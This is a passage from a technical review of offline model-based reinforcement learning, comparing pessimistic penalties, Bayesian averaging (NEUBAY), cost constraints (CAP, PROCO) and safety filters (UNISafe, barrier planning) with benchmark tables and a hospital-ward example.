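The benchmark results support this only in part. On twelve D4RL datasets, RAVL averages 77.3, EDAC 76.0 and MOBILE 80.0. RAVL used five-step rollouts on six of the datasets and beat EDAC there by an average of 5.8 points. On the other six, it used one-step rollouts and averaged 3.2 points less than EDAC. One-step rollouts leave the policy little extra freedom, because any imagined state unlike the recorded ones is untrained. But Sims and colleagues chose the rollout length separately for each dataset, so this is not a controlled comparison of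 rollout lengths.

RAVL's advantage is clearer in the earlier table. Its average rises slightly when the true dynamics replace the learned model, while MOBILE's falls by 58 points.

On a harder benchmark, where the program sees only images, RAVL averaged 37.6 and the method it modifies averaged 35.5, a small difference given the variation between runs. Sims and colleagues kept the model-uncertainty penalty on this benchmark because it improved results even with pessimistic critics.

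### What a successful penalty is correcting

A higher score after adding a penalty therefore doesn't show that the model was at fault. Sims and colleagues go further and argue that existing penalties work on D4RL mainly by steering policies away from edge-of-reach states. MOPO's penalty does tend to be high where RAVL's critics disagree, but the correlations are modest, at 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets. They could also mean that RAVL corrects some model error by accident, since its critics disagree most far from the recorded data, where the model is also least reliable. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the D4RL models are unusually accurate and that model error and the edge-of-reach problem may occur together elsewhere.

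The total overestimate can be split into two parts:

critic's estimate − real return = (critic's estimate − return in the model) + (return in the model − real return)

The gap between the critic's prediction and the real return is the sum of the value-learning error and the model's error for this policy. If the critic predicts 900, full-length rollouts in the model return 300, and the real robot's return is 280, value learning accounts for 600 of the 620-point error and the model for the other 20. A hospital could measure the value-learning error without treating anyone, because it involves only the critic and the model. Measuring the model's error still requires outside evidence.

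Other signs can help to tell the two faults apart:

| What to check | If value learning is at fault | If the policy exploits the model |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's values | Can exceed anything the rewards allow | Stay within what the predicted rewards allow |
| Imagined reward per step | Close to the real one | Often higher, unless the model misses early endings |
| Disagreement between critics | Highest at the last imagined step | No particular pattern |
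| Longer rollouts without a penalty | Values fall and performance improves | Performance gets worse |
| A more accurate model | Performance may collapse as penalties shrink | Performance usually improves |

Ni and colleagues' results match the left-hand column for rollout length. Their agent, NEUBAY, uses no penalty and ends a rollout when model uncertainty passes a threshold. The strictest threshold they tried cut the average score on twelve D4RL datasets from 80.1 to 22.5, and estimated values rose far above actual performance. Shorter rollouts accumulate less model error, so model error is unlikely to be the cause. The hopper's medium dataset was an exception, because adding a penalty there raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 even with long rollouts, which suggests that model error contributed to the low score.

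Results for the four-legged robot ANYmal D look more like model exploitation. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) reports that, without a penalty, the policy earned more imagined reward but visited more uncertain states. A stronger penalty reduced both. This pattern is only a warning sign of exploitation, since any restriction on a policy can lower its imagined reward.

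In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained policies in learned models of the same robot and tested them in a separate physics simulation. Every model Singh trained from scratch led to a policy that fell or stood still. Training used 100-step rollouts, so untrained values at the states where rollouts end are a less likely explanation here than in methods that stop after five steps. The robot also never falls in the published recording, so a model fitted to it has no examples of falling, the most important outcome to predict.

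Singh's results also make the last sign in the table less reliable. After brief extra training, 18 copies of a published model all predicted the test physics better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. But 13 of them produced policies that failed, while the original had produced a policy that walked. So a model can predict better and yet produce a worse policy for reasons unrelated to vanishing penalties.

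Two other papers kept the same general kind of world model but changed the learning procedure. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) found that MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never beat simply imitating the recorded behaviour on the datasets they tested outside robot locomotion. They then kept MOPO's world model but replaced its actor-critic method with ReBRAC, a model-free method that keeps the policy near the recorded behaviour. The combination beat the older model-based methods on six of nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three. Poor policy learning was evidently part of the problem, though staying near the recorded behaviour also protects against model errors.

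*Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2024) reversed the sign of MOPO's penalty, so that uncertain steps earned a bonus. On the half-cheetah's medium data, the bonus beat using no penalty, which is hard to explain if uncertain predictions are always harmful. Rollouts that favor uncertain steps may help by training the critic on more states. Ni and colleagues note that the optimistic version did worse on other D4RL tasks.

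### Which methods the problem affects

Edge-of-reach states arise when a program cuts rollouts short and relies on a learned value at the cut. Exact planning in a finite model avoids this problem because every sweep of value iteration updates every state. This applies to the ward example, ICU-Sepsis and the finite core of a DAC-MDP. Their values can be wrong only if the model or its completion rule is wrong.

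Sims and colleagues include MOReL among the methods that fail, because its penalty also disappears under the true dynamics. But MOReL's rollouts can be so long that an error at the end would have little effect on the values at the start. Model exploitation is therefore more likely to explain why MOReL performed worse without the failure state.

The paper's conclusion about COMBO and RAMBO is also less certain than the paper suggests. Neither method relies on an uncertainty penalty, and the true-dynamics experiment did not test them. COMBO's adjustment would remain even with a perfect model.

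Kim and Sreenath's IDI, by contrast, looks vulnerable to errors in the critic, because its short rollouts end with the critic's value estimate. Its main protection is that it also keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

Full-length rollouts remove the edge almost entirely. In *ADM-V2*, Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) run their model to the end of the episode, which can take 1,000 steps on D4RL's robots. *ADM-V2* reports the best results to date for this approach on D4RL and on NeoRL, a similar collection, while other models deteriorated as their errors accumulated. The method still uses an uncertainty penalty, and according to Ni and colleagues, *ADM-V2*'s longest rollouts helped most when that penalty was strong and could lower performance when it was weak.

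## Choosing how much pessimism to apply

Every cautious method has at least one setting that controls how cautious it is, such as MOPO's penalty weight λ, MOReL's failure reward −κ or a detector's threshold. The designer cannot tell which setting is best from the ward's two patients on treatment c, and so has to choose it from other facts about the problem.

### What should drive the choice

Pessimism gives up less potential benefit when the logged decisions were good, because a new policy has less room to improve on them. Treatment b saves 60% of deteriorating patients, so a perfect c would save 40 more in every hundred. If b saved 95%, c could save at most five more, while a bad c could lead to dozens more deaths.

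The right amount of pessimism also depends on how many alternatives the data covers, apart from how good the recorded decisions were. If mediocre doctors often chose different treatments for similar patients, a planner can combine the best of their choices without leaving the region the data supports. If the doctors nearly always did the same thing, almost any improvement means trying something with little data behind it, so a planner with a strong penalty will recommend roughly what they already did.

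The worse a failure would be, the surer the designer should be before letting the planner risk it. Suppose treatment b saves 60% of patients and treatment c saves either 90% or 30%. Switching from b to c could then gain as many survivors as it could lose, so a planner that maximizes expected survivors should use c whenever the higher figure is more likely. A hospital that considers a death caused by an unproven treatment ten times as bad as a death the treatment would have prevented needs to be 91% sure of the higher figure before using c.

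The right amount of pessimism also depends on whether anyone can correct a mistake after deployment. Jackson and colleagues distinguish four settings: the developer deploys one policy and never changes it, tests several policies in the real environment before choosing one, switches between prepared policies after deployment, or continues training on new data. A wrong guess about c is permanent in the first setting but may harm only a few patients in the last.

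### Early evidence on measures and settings

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six uncertainty measures computed from neural network ensembles. They first checked how well each measure ranked the model's errors on data from policies it had not been trained on. For a harder test, they trained policies without a penalty, kept the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their real ones, and replayed the imagined steps in the simulator. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the true error, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship.

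| Measure | Half-cheetah, other policies' data | Half-cheetah, exploited steps | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploited steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
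| One network compared with the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation combines the spread each network predicts with the disagreement between networks. Its square, the sixth measure, did about as well. On the half-cheetah, even the best measures were less reliable on the steps a planner exploits, where a penalty is needed.

The measures were also better at detecting model errors than at detecting unfamiliar data. For the worst 10% of steps, the ensemble standard deviation scored 0.90 at detecting large errors and 0.79 at detecting points far from the recorded data, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the success of model-based methods, because a policy can take advantage of new situations that the model predicts correctly. But a hospital that wants its policy to stay close to established practice needs a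 separate constraint.

They then searched for the best uncertainty measure, λ, rollout length and number of networks on each of twelve D4RL datasets. The best rollout length ranged from 5 to 47 steps, whereas the MOPO paper tested only 1 and 5. On the six datasets where the search chose the ensemble standard deviation, the best λ ranged from 0.99 to 37.28. The settings also interact, because the largest disagreement among the networks tends to grow as more are added, so the same λ gives a heavier penalty.

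| Tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| MOPO with its developers' settings | 34.2 |
| One new setting for all datasets | 49.0 |
| Better of two new settings on each dataset | 57.8 |
| Separate search on each dataset | 65.2 |

These scores use an early version of D4RL and are not comparable with recent scores. The differences between rows are still informative because every row uses the same basic algorithm. Choosing settings for each dataset by testing in the real environment raised the score by 16 points over a single setting. Lu and colleagues call tuning λ for each environment unrealistic, and their single-setting version adjusts λ automatically during training.

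### An evaluation that counts the trials

Most published scores come from the second of Jackson and colleagues' settings, with no limit on the number of tests. In their own evaluation, Jackson and colleagues count the tests. They define a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each hyperparameter, so that developers cannot in effect propose a new method for every dataset.

For each of ten algorithms, Jackson and colleagues trained 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the range, and recorded many episodes from each. They simulated a designer who has eight of these policies and can test them one episode at a time. The designer uses a standard rule to divide the tests between policies that look good and policies that have had few tests. After each test, the algorithm's score is the true average return of the policy that currently looks best. They repeated this 500 times on each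 of nine datasets, which cover robot locomotion, a robot hand holding a pen, a kitchen and two mazes.

No algorithm was best on every dataset. ReBRAC ranked first for at least one number of tests on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. Both are model-free. On the six datasets outside locomotion, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth. Their original papers tested them only on locomotion, so their ranges of settings probably suit those tasks best. Jackson and colleagues also combined ReBRAC with IQL's method of favouring the better actions in the dataset. The combined algorithm, TD3-AWR, beat ReBRAC on six datasets and IQL on seven, regardless of the number of tests.

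In Jackson and colleagues' reimplementation, COMBO scored 3.1 on the hopper medium dataset, compared with a published 97.2. The difference could come from the settings or the code.

In benchmarks, model-based methods also usually receive the environment's exact rule for when an episode ends, for instance when a robot falls. Jackson and colleagues kept this setup to make comparisons fair, but call it unrealistic. A hospital could not provide such a rule, because it would have to recognise every fatal state in advance.

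### The case for averaging over plausible models

Ni and colleagues argue against pessimism as a general rule. Their simplest example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two arms that each pay 1 or 0. Arm 0 pays half the time, and the training data contains only pulls of arm 0. The models in an ensemble trained on this data make similar predictions for arm 0, but their predictions for arm 1 differ about ten times as much. An agent that subtracts a large enough multiple of this difference from each arm's predicted payout will pull arm 0 all 100 times, whatever arm 1 pays. Since it never tries arm 1, it never gets the data that would reduce the penalty.

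Their alternative replaces the worst case with an average:

max over policies π of E[ V_P(π) ]

The average covers the world models P, weighting each by its probability given the recorded data. NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", approximates these probabilities with an ensemble of 100 equally weighted networks. Each rollout uses one network throughout, and the policy can base its actions on what has happened so far in the episode, so training across many possible worlds teaches the agent to find out which kind of world it is in.

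Suppose arm 1 pays either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability. An agent could pull it five times and then stick with whichever arm looks better. This earns about 48 if arm 1 is bad, two less than the penalised agent's 50, and about 90 if arm 1 is good. Ni and colleagues also found a small loss in their tests when the unlogged arm was worse and a large gain when it was better. They prove that averaging beats the worst-case approach by a definite margin on some datasets, although the proof covers one specially constructed case.

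The argument depends on the agent having time to learn. On the ward, if all survival rates are equally likely beforehand, the two recoveries give c an average survival rate of 0.75, compared with 0.595 for b, so an averaging agent would choose c. NEUBAY's memory covers only one episode. If each patient is an episode, it would give c to every deteriorating patient and never learn from the deaths.

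If the whole ward counted as one episode, the agent could learn from each patient. Suppose it always gives the treatment with the highest current average survival rate. If c saves three in ten, the agent would use it on three or four patients before switching to b, causing about one extra death. If c saves nine in ten, the agent would save nearly 30 more of the next hundred patients. The prior also affects how cautious the agent is. A prior that counts as much as 30 patients with a 55% survival rate would rank b first from the start.

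### Why NEUBAY needs long rollouts

Removing the penalty also removes a safeguard against the critic's overestimates, so NEUBAY relies on long rollouts instead. As with edge-of-reach errors, discounting shrinks the critic's share of the value estimate as the rollout gets longer, so more of the estimate comes from predicted rewards, which are usually less biased.

The price is that model errors have longer to accumulate. NEUBAY stops a rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the record. It also uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each network and so limits how far one step can move the predicted state. Without it, the largest errors grew explosively in 16 of 18 tests. Most tasks ended up with many rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. On the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, fixed rollout lengths did worse:

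| Rollout length | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 14.8 |
| 10 steps | 24.8 |
| 256 steps | 70.6 |
| Until disagreement is too high | 80.1 |

### Where averaging wins and where caution wins

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from D4RL and NeoRL. The last column shows the conservative model-based method with the highest average on each group of tasks.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
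|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| D4RL robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| D4RL ant mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

Conservative methods have the higher average in every row. NEUBAY had the best mean score on seven datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on three. Ni and colleagues also grouped the datasets by quality and coverage, and counted how often NEUBAY was statistically indistinguishable from the best method:

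| Logged decisions | Coverage | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Any | 11 | 5 |
| Middling | Moderate | 7 | 5 |
| Middling | Narrow | 15 | 3 |

The clearest pattern is that averaging does badly when coverage is narrow. The evidence on poor data is weaker, since NEUBAY scored 0 on three of those 11 datasets. High variability also makes it easier for a method to count as "among the best". On the hopper's random data, for example, NEUBAY averaged 24.5 with a standard deviation of 28.5, so its average is hard to distinguish from VIPO's 33.4.

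The locomotion results don't show much benefit from adapting after deployment either. When Ni and colleagues removed the agent's memory, its average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion but rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. But in the ant mazes, removing memory cut the average from 43.2 to 1.3 on the four mazes that NEUBAY could sometimes solve.

In the two largest mazes, NEUBAY scored 0.0 and 0.5, compared with about 60 for LEQ, which is designed to underestimate values. Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY made its maze results worse. The success of one conservative method therefore does not imply that other forms of conservatism will help.

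### Why a better average may not be acceptable

The bandit agent loses only a few rewards by experimenting, but a failed experiment could destroy a power plant. Suppose the recorded control setting produces output worth 100. An untested setting produces 110 in 99 of 100 plausible models, and in the last one it destroys the plant, for a value of 0. The untested setting's average value is 108.9, so an agent that maximizes the average across models will choose it.

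Valuing destruction at −1,000 lowers the average to 98.9, so the agent keeps the recorded setting. This works only if at least one model in the ensemble predicts the disaster. A hundred networks trained on a record without accidents may all predict 110, and averaging alone would then give the agent no reason to avoid the risk.

Hospitals test uncertain treatments openly, with the patients' consent and rules for stopping early. An averaging agent would test them during ordinary care. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings that allow adaptation, and suggest adding uncertainty penalties back in safety-critical domains.

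*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy that never experiments has its own risk for robots that learn from expert demonstrations and real trials. If the cautious policy also collects the new data, it avoids uncertain states, so the model stays poor there. A disturbance may still push the robot into one of those states.

Chen and colleagues therefore train a second policy just to collect data. It searches for uncertain states from which the main policy can still return to expert-like behaviour. This explorer acts for 150 steps of a 500-step episode, in bursts of ten, and developers remove it before deployment. Chen and colleagues report better imitation from the same number of environment steps in simulated locomotion, navigation and manipulation. But the method relies on the world model to predict whether the robot can recover, and the model has the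 least data in these uncertain states. It could wrongly predict that the robot can recover from a hazard missing from the data.

### Tuning without trials

The return in the model cannot be used to choose λ, because a planner with λ = 0 maximises exactly that return and will always score highest. Comparing penalised returns also favours λ = 0, because a penalty can only lower them. Accuracy on held-out records doesn't help either, since the model is the same for every λ. For κ, known limits on the rewards rule out values that make failure attractive, but they don't show where to set the detector's threshold.

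Ni and colleagues' tests with added penalties show how much the best value varies:

| Dataset | Score without a penalty | Best λ tried | Score with that λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random (D4RL) | 24.5 | 0.04 | 48.2 |
| Hopper, medium (D4RL) | 54.2 | 0.2 | 105.8 |
| Pen, human demonstrations (D4RL) | 20.8 | 1 | 35.9 |
| Walker, low quality (NeoRL) | 43.9 | 5 | 53.2 |

A λ of 5, the best choice for the last dataset, lowers the score on the hopper's mixed data from 110.6 to 28.8. Across the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, the best single λ averages 80.4, but choosing the best of the five values for each dataset would raise the average to 86.8. This 6.4-point gain is larger than VIPO's 3.5-point lead over NEUBAY, but it requires testing in the real environment.

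NEUBAY drops λ but still needs tuning. Ni and colleagues tuned two other settings for each dataset, the learning rate of the memory and the share of real data in training. On D4RL locomotion they tried 15 combinations and reported the one that did best in the true environment. The best learning rate varied by a factor of 100 between datasets. They list choosing these settings without testing in the true environment as future work.

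A few real tests can also be misleading. Among ReBRAC policies trained on the hopper's medium data, Jackson and colleagues found some they call *distractor policies*, which had lower average returns than the most consistent policies but higher returns in their best episodes. When a designer tried each policy once, the chance of preferring a distractor increased with the number of policies tried.

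Suppose a steady policy always scores 100, while five distractor policies each score 110 half the time and 60 otherwise, averaging 85. If each policy is tested once, there is a 97% chance that a distractor gets the highest score. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to whole policies. In a safety-critical system, it favours policies with occasional bad episodes, which may not appear in so few tests.

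Without trials, a designer can still check how much the decision depends on λ. In the ward example, the count penalty leads to treatment b for every λ from about 0.73 to 3.8, so the exact value hardly matters. If the recommended treatment changed several times over a plausible range of λ, the record would not be enough to settle which treatment to use.

### Comparing the approaches

The table matches each approach to the conditions that suit it, with a typical method in brackets.

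| Approach | What it assumes | Typical failure | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-only models (DAC-MDP) | The record contains every kind of outcome that matters, and similar cases behave alike | Gives zero probability to disasters that nobody recorded | Well-covered problems where failures appear in the record |
| Failure states (MOReL) | The detector recognises unreliable predictions, and no real outcome is worse than the failure state | Rejects good but rarely tried actions, and misses rare harms of common ones | Irreversible harm, no adaptation, and a record that covers an acceptable policy |
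| Penalties (MOPO) | The uncertainty measure tracks model error, and λ has a suitable scale | Trusts errors that the networks share, or becomes too timid when λ is high | Varied records where brief use of uncertain actions is tolerable |
| Worst-case models (RAMBO) | The set of models includes the real world and its serious failures | Too cautious with a wide set, or falsely reassuring if training misses the worst model | Problems where experts can list the possible failures and errors differ greatly in their consequences |
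| Bayesian averaging (NEUBAY) | The model probabilities are sensible, and the agent can learn from its mistakes in time | Tries harmful actions, and performs poorly on narrow records | Poor logged decisions or moderate coverage, with reversible mistakes |

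## Adding known hazards: cost models, barriers and safety filters

Pessimism steers a planner away from outcomes that the data leave uncertain, but not from well-documented dangers. Suppose a lorry's log contains 10,000 fast passes through a sharp bend, ten of which ended in a crash. Every detector marks the action as supported, and a count penalty of λ/√N is only 0.01λ. The model correctly predicts a crash risk of one in a thousand. If driving fast earns 3 points per trip and the penalty for a crash is 1,000, the planner will drive fast, because the expected loss from crashes is only 1 point per trip. Raising the crash penalty to 5,000 would stop it, but if driving fast also earned a bonus of 3 for arriving on time, the planner would drive fast again.

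Accurate predictions don't guarantee safety either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe. For example, a model trained to predict delivery times might not distinguish a child at the roadside from a bin.

### Limits on cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps harm apart from reward. Each step has a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward r(s, a), and the planner looks for

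max over policies of E[ Σ γ^t · r(sₜ, aₜ) ], subject to E[ Σ γ^t · c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ C

If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the trip, and nothing else has a cost, the undiscounted expected cost of a trip is the probability of a crash. With a limit of C = 0.0001, a policy that always takes the bend fast breaks the limit regardless of the bonus, but one that does so on one trip in ten meets it, because the limit applies to the average over trips.

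A common way to solve such problems is to subtract λ · (expected cost − C) from the expected reward, raising λ while the cost is above the limit and lowering it otherwise. λ therefore ends up larger when harmful behaviour earns more reward. In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) argue that this soft constraint still leaves some chance of a violation, especially offline, where costs are hard to estimate. In states with an expected future cost of zero, their policy maximises reward while keeping that cost at zero. In all other states, it ignores reward and minimises future cost.

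### CAP: inflating the predicted cost

A limit on predicted cost is little protection if the model underestimates the cost, and a planner in search of reward tends to find such errors. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add the model's uncertainty to the cost. Their method, CAP, requires that rollouts in the model satisfy

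E[ Σ γ^t · ( c(sₜ, aₜ) + γβ · u(sₜ, aₜ) ) ] ≤ C

Here u is at least as large as the model's error for the state-action pair, and β is an upper bound on future cost, which is 1/(1 − γ) if each step costs between 0 and 1. The argument is the same as MOPO's, with cost in place of reward. Any policy that keeps the inflated cost within the limit in the model also keeps the original cost within the limit in the real world.

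For problems with finitely many states, Ma and colleagues give a formula for u that makes this hold with probability 1 − δ:

u(s, a) = √( |S|/(8n) · ln(4|S||A|/δ) )

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of visits to the pair. Replacing the 4 with 4K covers every policy used in K episodes of training, so that with the same probability none of them breaks the limit. The formula demands a great deal of data. In a problem the size of ICU-Sepsis, reducing u to 0.05 at 95% confidence would take about 505,000 visits to every pair. Ma and colleagues concede that no policy may be able to satisfy a limit this strict.

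In practice they use κ/√n and adjust κ after each real episode:

κ ← κ + α · (observed cost − C)

If α is 0.01 and an episode's cost is 20 above the limit, κ rises by 0.2. An episode whose cost is below the limit lowers κ, though never below 0.

Ma and colleagues first tested this on 100 random grid worlds of 64 squares. Planning without a penalty eventually found the best policy but broke the cost limit most often during training. Fixed values of κ also led to violations and lower returns. With the adjustable κ, the planner came close to the best return and did not break the cost limit in any of the 100 worlds.

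Two harder tasks were a half-cheetah with a speed limit and a racing car that is controlled from images and must never skid. The baselines have no world model. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts λ as described above, and FOCOPS projects each policy update back towards the constraint.

| Task and cost limit | Method | Training episodes | Episodes with a violation | Final return | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
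| Half-cheetah, 152 | CAP | 100 | 1.7 | 1,456 | 144 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 108 | 1,437 | 151 |
| | FOCOPS | 1,000 | 203 | 1,591 | 160 |
| Racing car, 0 | CAP | 200 | 93 | 21.7 | 0.4 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 101 | −3.2 | 0.0 |
| | FOCOPS | 1,000 | 581 | 23.4 | 0.8 |

CAP's advantage on the half-cheetah comes partly from needing a tenth as many episodes. On the racing car, CAP still skidded in nearly half of its training episodes. PPO-Lagrangian stopped skidding but earned a lower return than random actions.

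CAP adjusts κ only in response to real episodes, so it is not an offline method, and it raises κ only after an episode has exceeded the limit. The theorem doesn't cover the version with adjustable κ. For the half-cheetah, u is the same predicted spread that MOPO uses, which can be small where data is scarce.

### PROCO: hazards from a written description

A record without violations gives a cost model no examples of them to learn from, and it doesn't show when a violation has become unavoidable. Suppose a test robot is moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second. It cannot turn, and it can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If a technician catches it 1 metre from the wall, the record shows an undamaged robot, although a collision was certain without the technician. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning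 Safe Policies Offline*, call such states safe but infeasible.

Their method, PROCO, gets the missing knowledge from text:

1. A language model reads a description of the state variables and of the safety rule, and writes a cost function that labels each state safe or unsafe. Its instructions ask for a stricter rule than the description, which might mean labelling the robot unsafe at 20 centimetres from the wall and not only on contact.
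2. A program checks the cost function against up to 100 recorded violations, if there are any, and requires it to catch them all. The share of the safe record that it labels unsafe must also fall within a preset range. If the function fails, the language model receives feedback and tries again.
3. An ensemble of world models simulates short rollouts from recorded states, with random noise added to the policy's actions. PROCO keeps only the rollouts that reach an unsafe state.
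4. A value function learns from these rollouts and the relabelled record which states are infeasible.
5. An existing offline method trains the policy on the original record and uses this value function to judge safety.

Leaving out discounting, the value in step 4 satisfies

V(s) = max{ h(s), minₐ max over models of V(s′) }

where h(s) is positive for unsafe states and negative or zero for safe ones. The equation records the worst moment on the way instead of adding up costs. V is positive if a violation follows under some model even when the policy chooses the best available actions. The stricter rule in step 1 helps here, because rollouts reach an "unsafe" state sooner and model errors have less time to accumulate.

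Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robots that must avoid obstacles or keep to a speed limit. They removed all unsafe data from the public records and set aside 100 violations per task for step 2. The table shows averages for three offline safety methods with and without PROCO. Rewards are relative to the lowest and highest returns in the record. A policy counts as safe if its scaled cost is at most 1, so it may still commit some violations.

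| Method | Reward alone | Cost alone | Safe tasks alone | Reward with PROCO | Cost with PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |

Imitating the violation-free record was not safe either. Its average cost was 4.44, and it was safe on none of the tasks. Conservative estimates of future cost don't help much when the data contains no costs. CCAC, which makes such estimates, averaged 12.55.

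PROCO makes policies safer but greatly reduces their reward. On one navigation task, CAPS with PROCO reached a cost of 0 with a reward of 0.02, so the robot made hardly any progress. The trade-off was better on some tasks with speed limits, where FISOR with PROCO reached rewards of 0.48 on the half-cheetah and 0.52 on the ant, both at zero cost. Removing any one of the world model, the request for strictness or the checks in step 2 made the policies less safe. Longer rollouts also reduced safety in the navigation tasks, where the world model is less accurate.

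Xue and colleagues prove that the value function identifies every infeasible state if three conditions hold: γ is close enough to 1, a violation always follows an infeasible state within a fixed number of steps, and the ensemble contains the true dynamics for every state and action. They acknowledge that the last condition rarely holds. The checks in step 2 can also all miss a hazard that appears in neither the description nor the recorded violations.

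### UNISafe: treating unfamiliar outcomes as failures

Nobody can list every way a tower of blocks might fall, so *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) also counts unfamiliar predictions as failures. Its system, UNISafe, is a *safety filter*, a program that checks the actions of any policy or human operator and replaces those that seem dangerous.

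The filter relies on a world model trained on camera images, and such a model can invent an escape. In one test, the record contained no examples of a simulated car entering a forbidden area. When the model imagined the car driving in, the car jumped to a safe place in the next frame. UNISafe guards against this with a safety margin that has two parts:

margin = min{ ℓ(z), κ · (ε − u) }

Here z is the compressed state, and ℓ(z) is negative when a classifier recognises a failure. The second part is negative when the uncertainty u exceeds a threshold ε, regardless of what the imagined image shows. This has much the same effect as MOReL's failure state.

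*Reachability analysis* then works out from which states failure is inevitable:

V(z) = min{ margin(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

This is PROCO's equation with the signs reversed and a single model. A negative V means the robot will fail whatever it does. Later success can't make up for a failure, because the equation keeps only the lowest margin on the path. If the proposed action leads to a state with a sufficiently high V, the filter lets it through. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest V. If that action is also too uncertain, the robot halts.

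To measure u, Seo and colleagues train an ensemble of networks. They compute the uncertainty of the networks' combined prediction and subtract the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. The difference reflects disagreement due to lack of data and excludes randomness in the environment.

*Conformal prediction* sets ε, the uncertainty score below which a step passes as familiar. Each held-out run gives one level, which 95% of its uncertainty scores stay below. With 100 runs, ε is the 96th smallest of these levels. For a new run of the same kind, there is then at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of its steps pass as familiar. This limits false alarms, but not how many unfamiliar steps pass as familiar, because the held-out runs contain no unfamiliar steps.

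In a car simulation with known dynamics, the filter's accuracy depended heavily on ε. When the training data contained no failures, the calibrated filter classed 5% of unsafe states as safe. Raising ε by 0.3 increased that share to 56%.

In the main simulated test, a robot arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The recorded data contain 3,000 runs, including failures, and each safeguard was tested from 1,000 starting positions.

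| Safeguard | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures, with CQL's conservative loss | 63% | 33% | 4% |
| Known failures, with COMBO's conservative loss | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Filter trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe without separating out chance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

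Lowering value estimates in general, as CQL and COMBO do, worked worse than a filter that used only known failures. Seo and colleagues credit UNISafe with the lowest failure rate, but the version in the last row failed slightly less often. That version also left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. The results for the filter trained on successes suggest that logged failures are useful, although that filter also had only half as many runs to learn from.

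UNISafe still fails in one run out of five. Seo and colleagues also tried it on a real robot arm playing Jenga, but they claim no guarantee for the filter as a whole. The filter assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state, and a familiar prediction can still be wrong.

### A barrier at every step of the plan

A safety filter corrects actions chosen by another component, whereas *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) makes safety part of the search for a plan. Planners in learned world models usually sample many action sequences and then penalise or reject the unsafe ones. However, a high reward can outweigh a penalty, and rejection may leave no sequences. If one sequence in 10,000 is safe, a sample of 512 will include a safe one only about 5% of the time.

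Younger treats real violations as an absorbing failure set, so the first one ends the episode. A network learns to predict the distance to the nearest violation. Subtracting a buffer ε from this distance gives the *barrier function* h, and every step of the plan must satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state)

With α = 0.05, a robot 1 metre outside the buffer must still be at least 0.95 metres away after one step and 0.60 metres after ten. It can keep approaching the buffer but cannot enter it, as long as the model's predictions are right.

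The planner starts from a small sampled plan. It linearizes the networks around that plan, solves the simplified problem with the barrier imposed at all ten steps, and repeats this up to 40 times. If the process converges to a plan that meets the barrier, the planner certifies that the plan is safe in the model and that no small change would improve it there.

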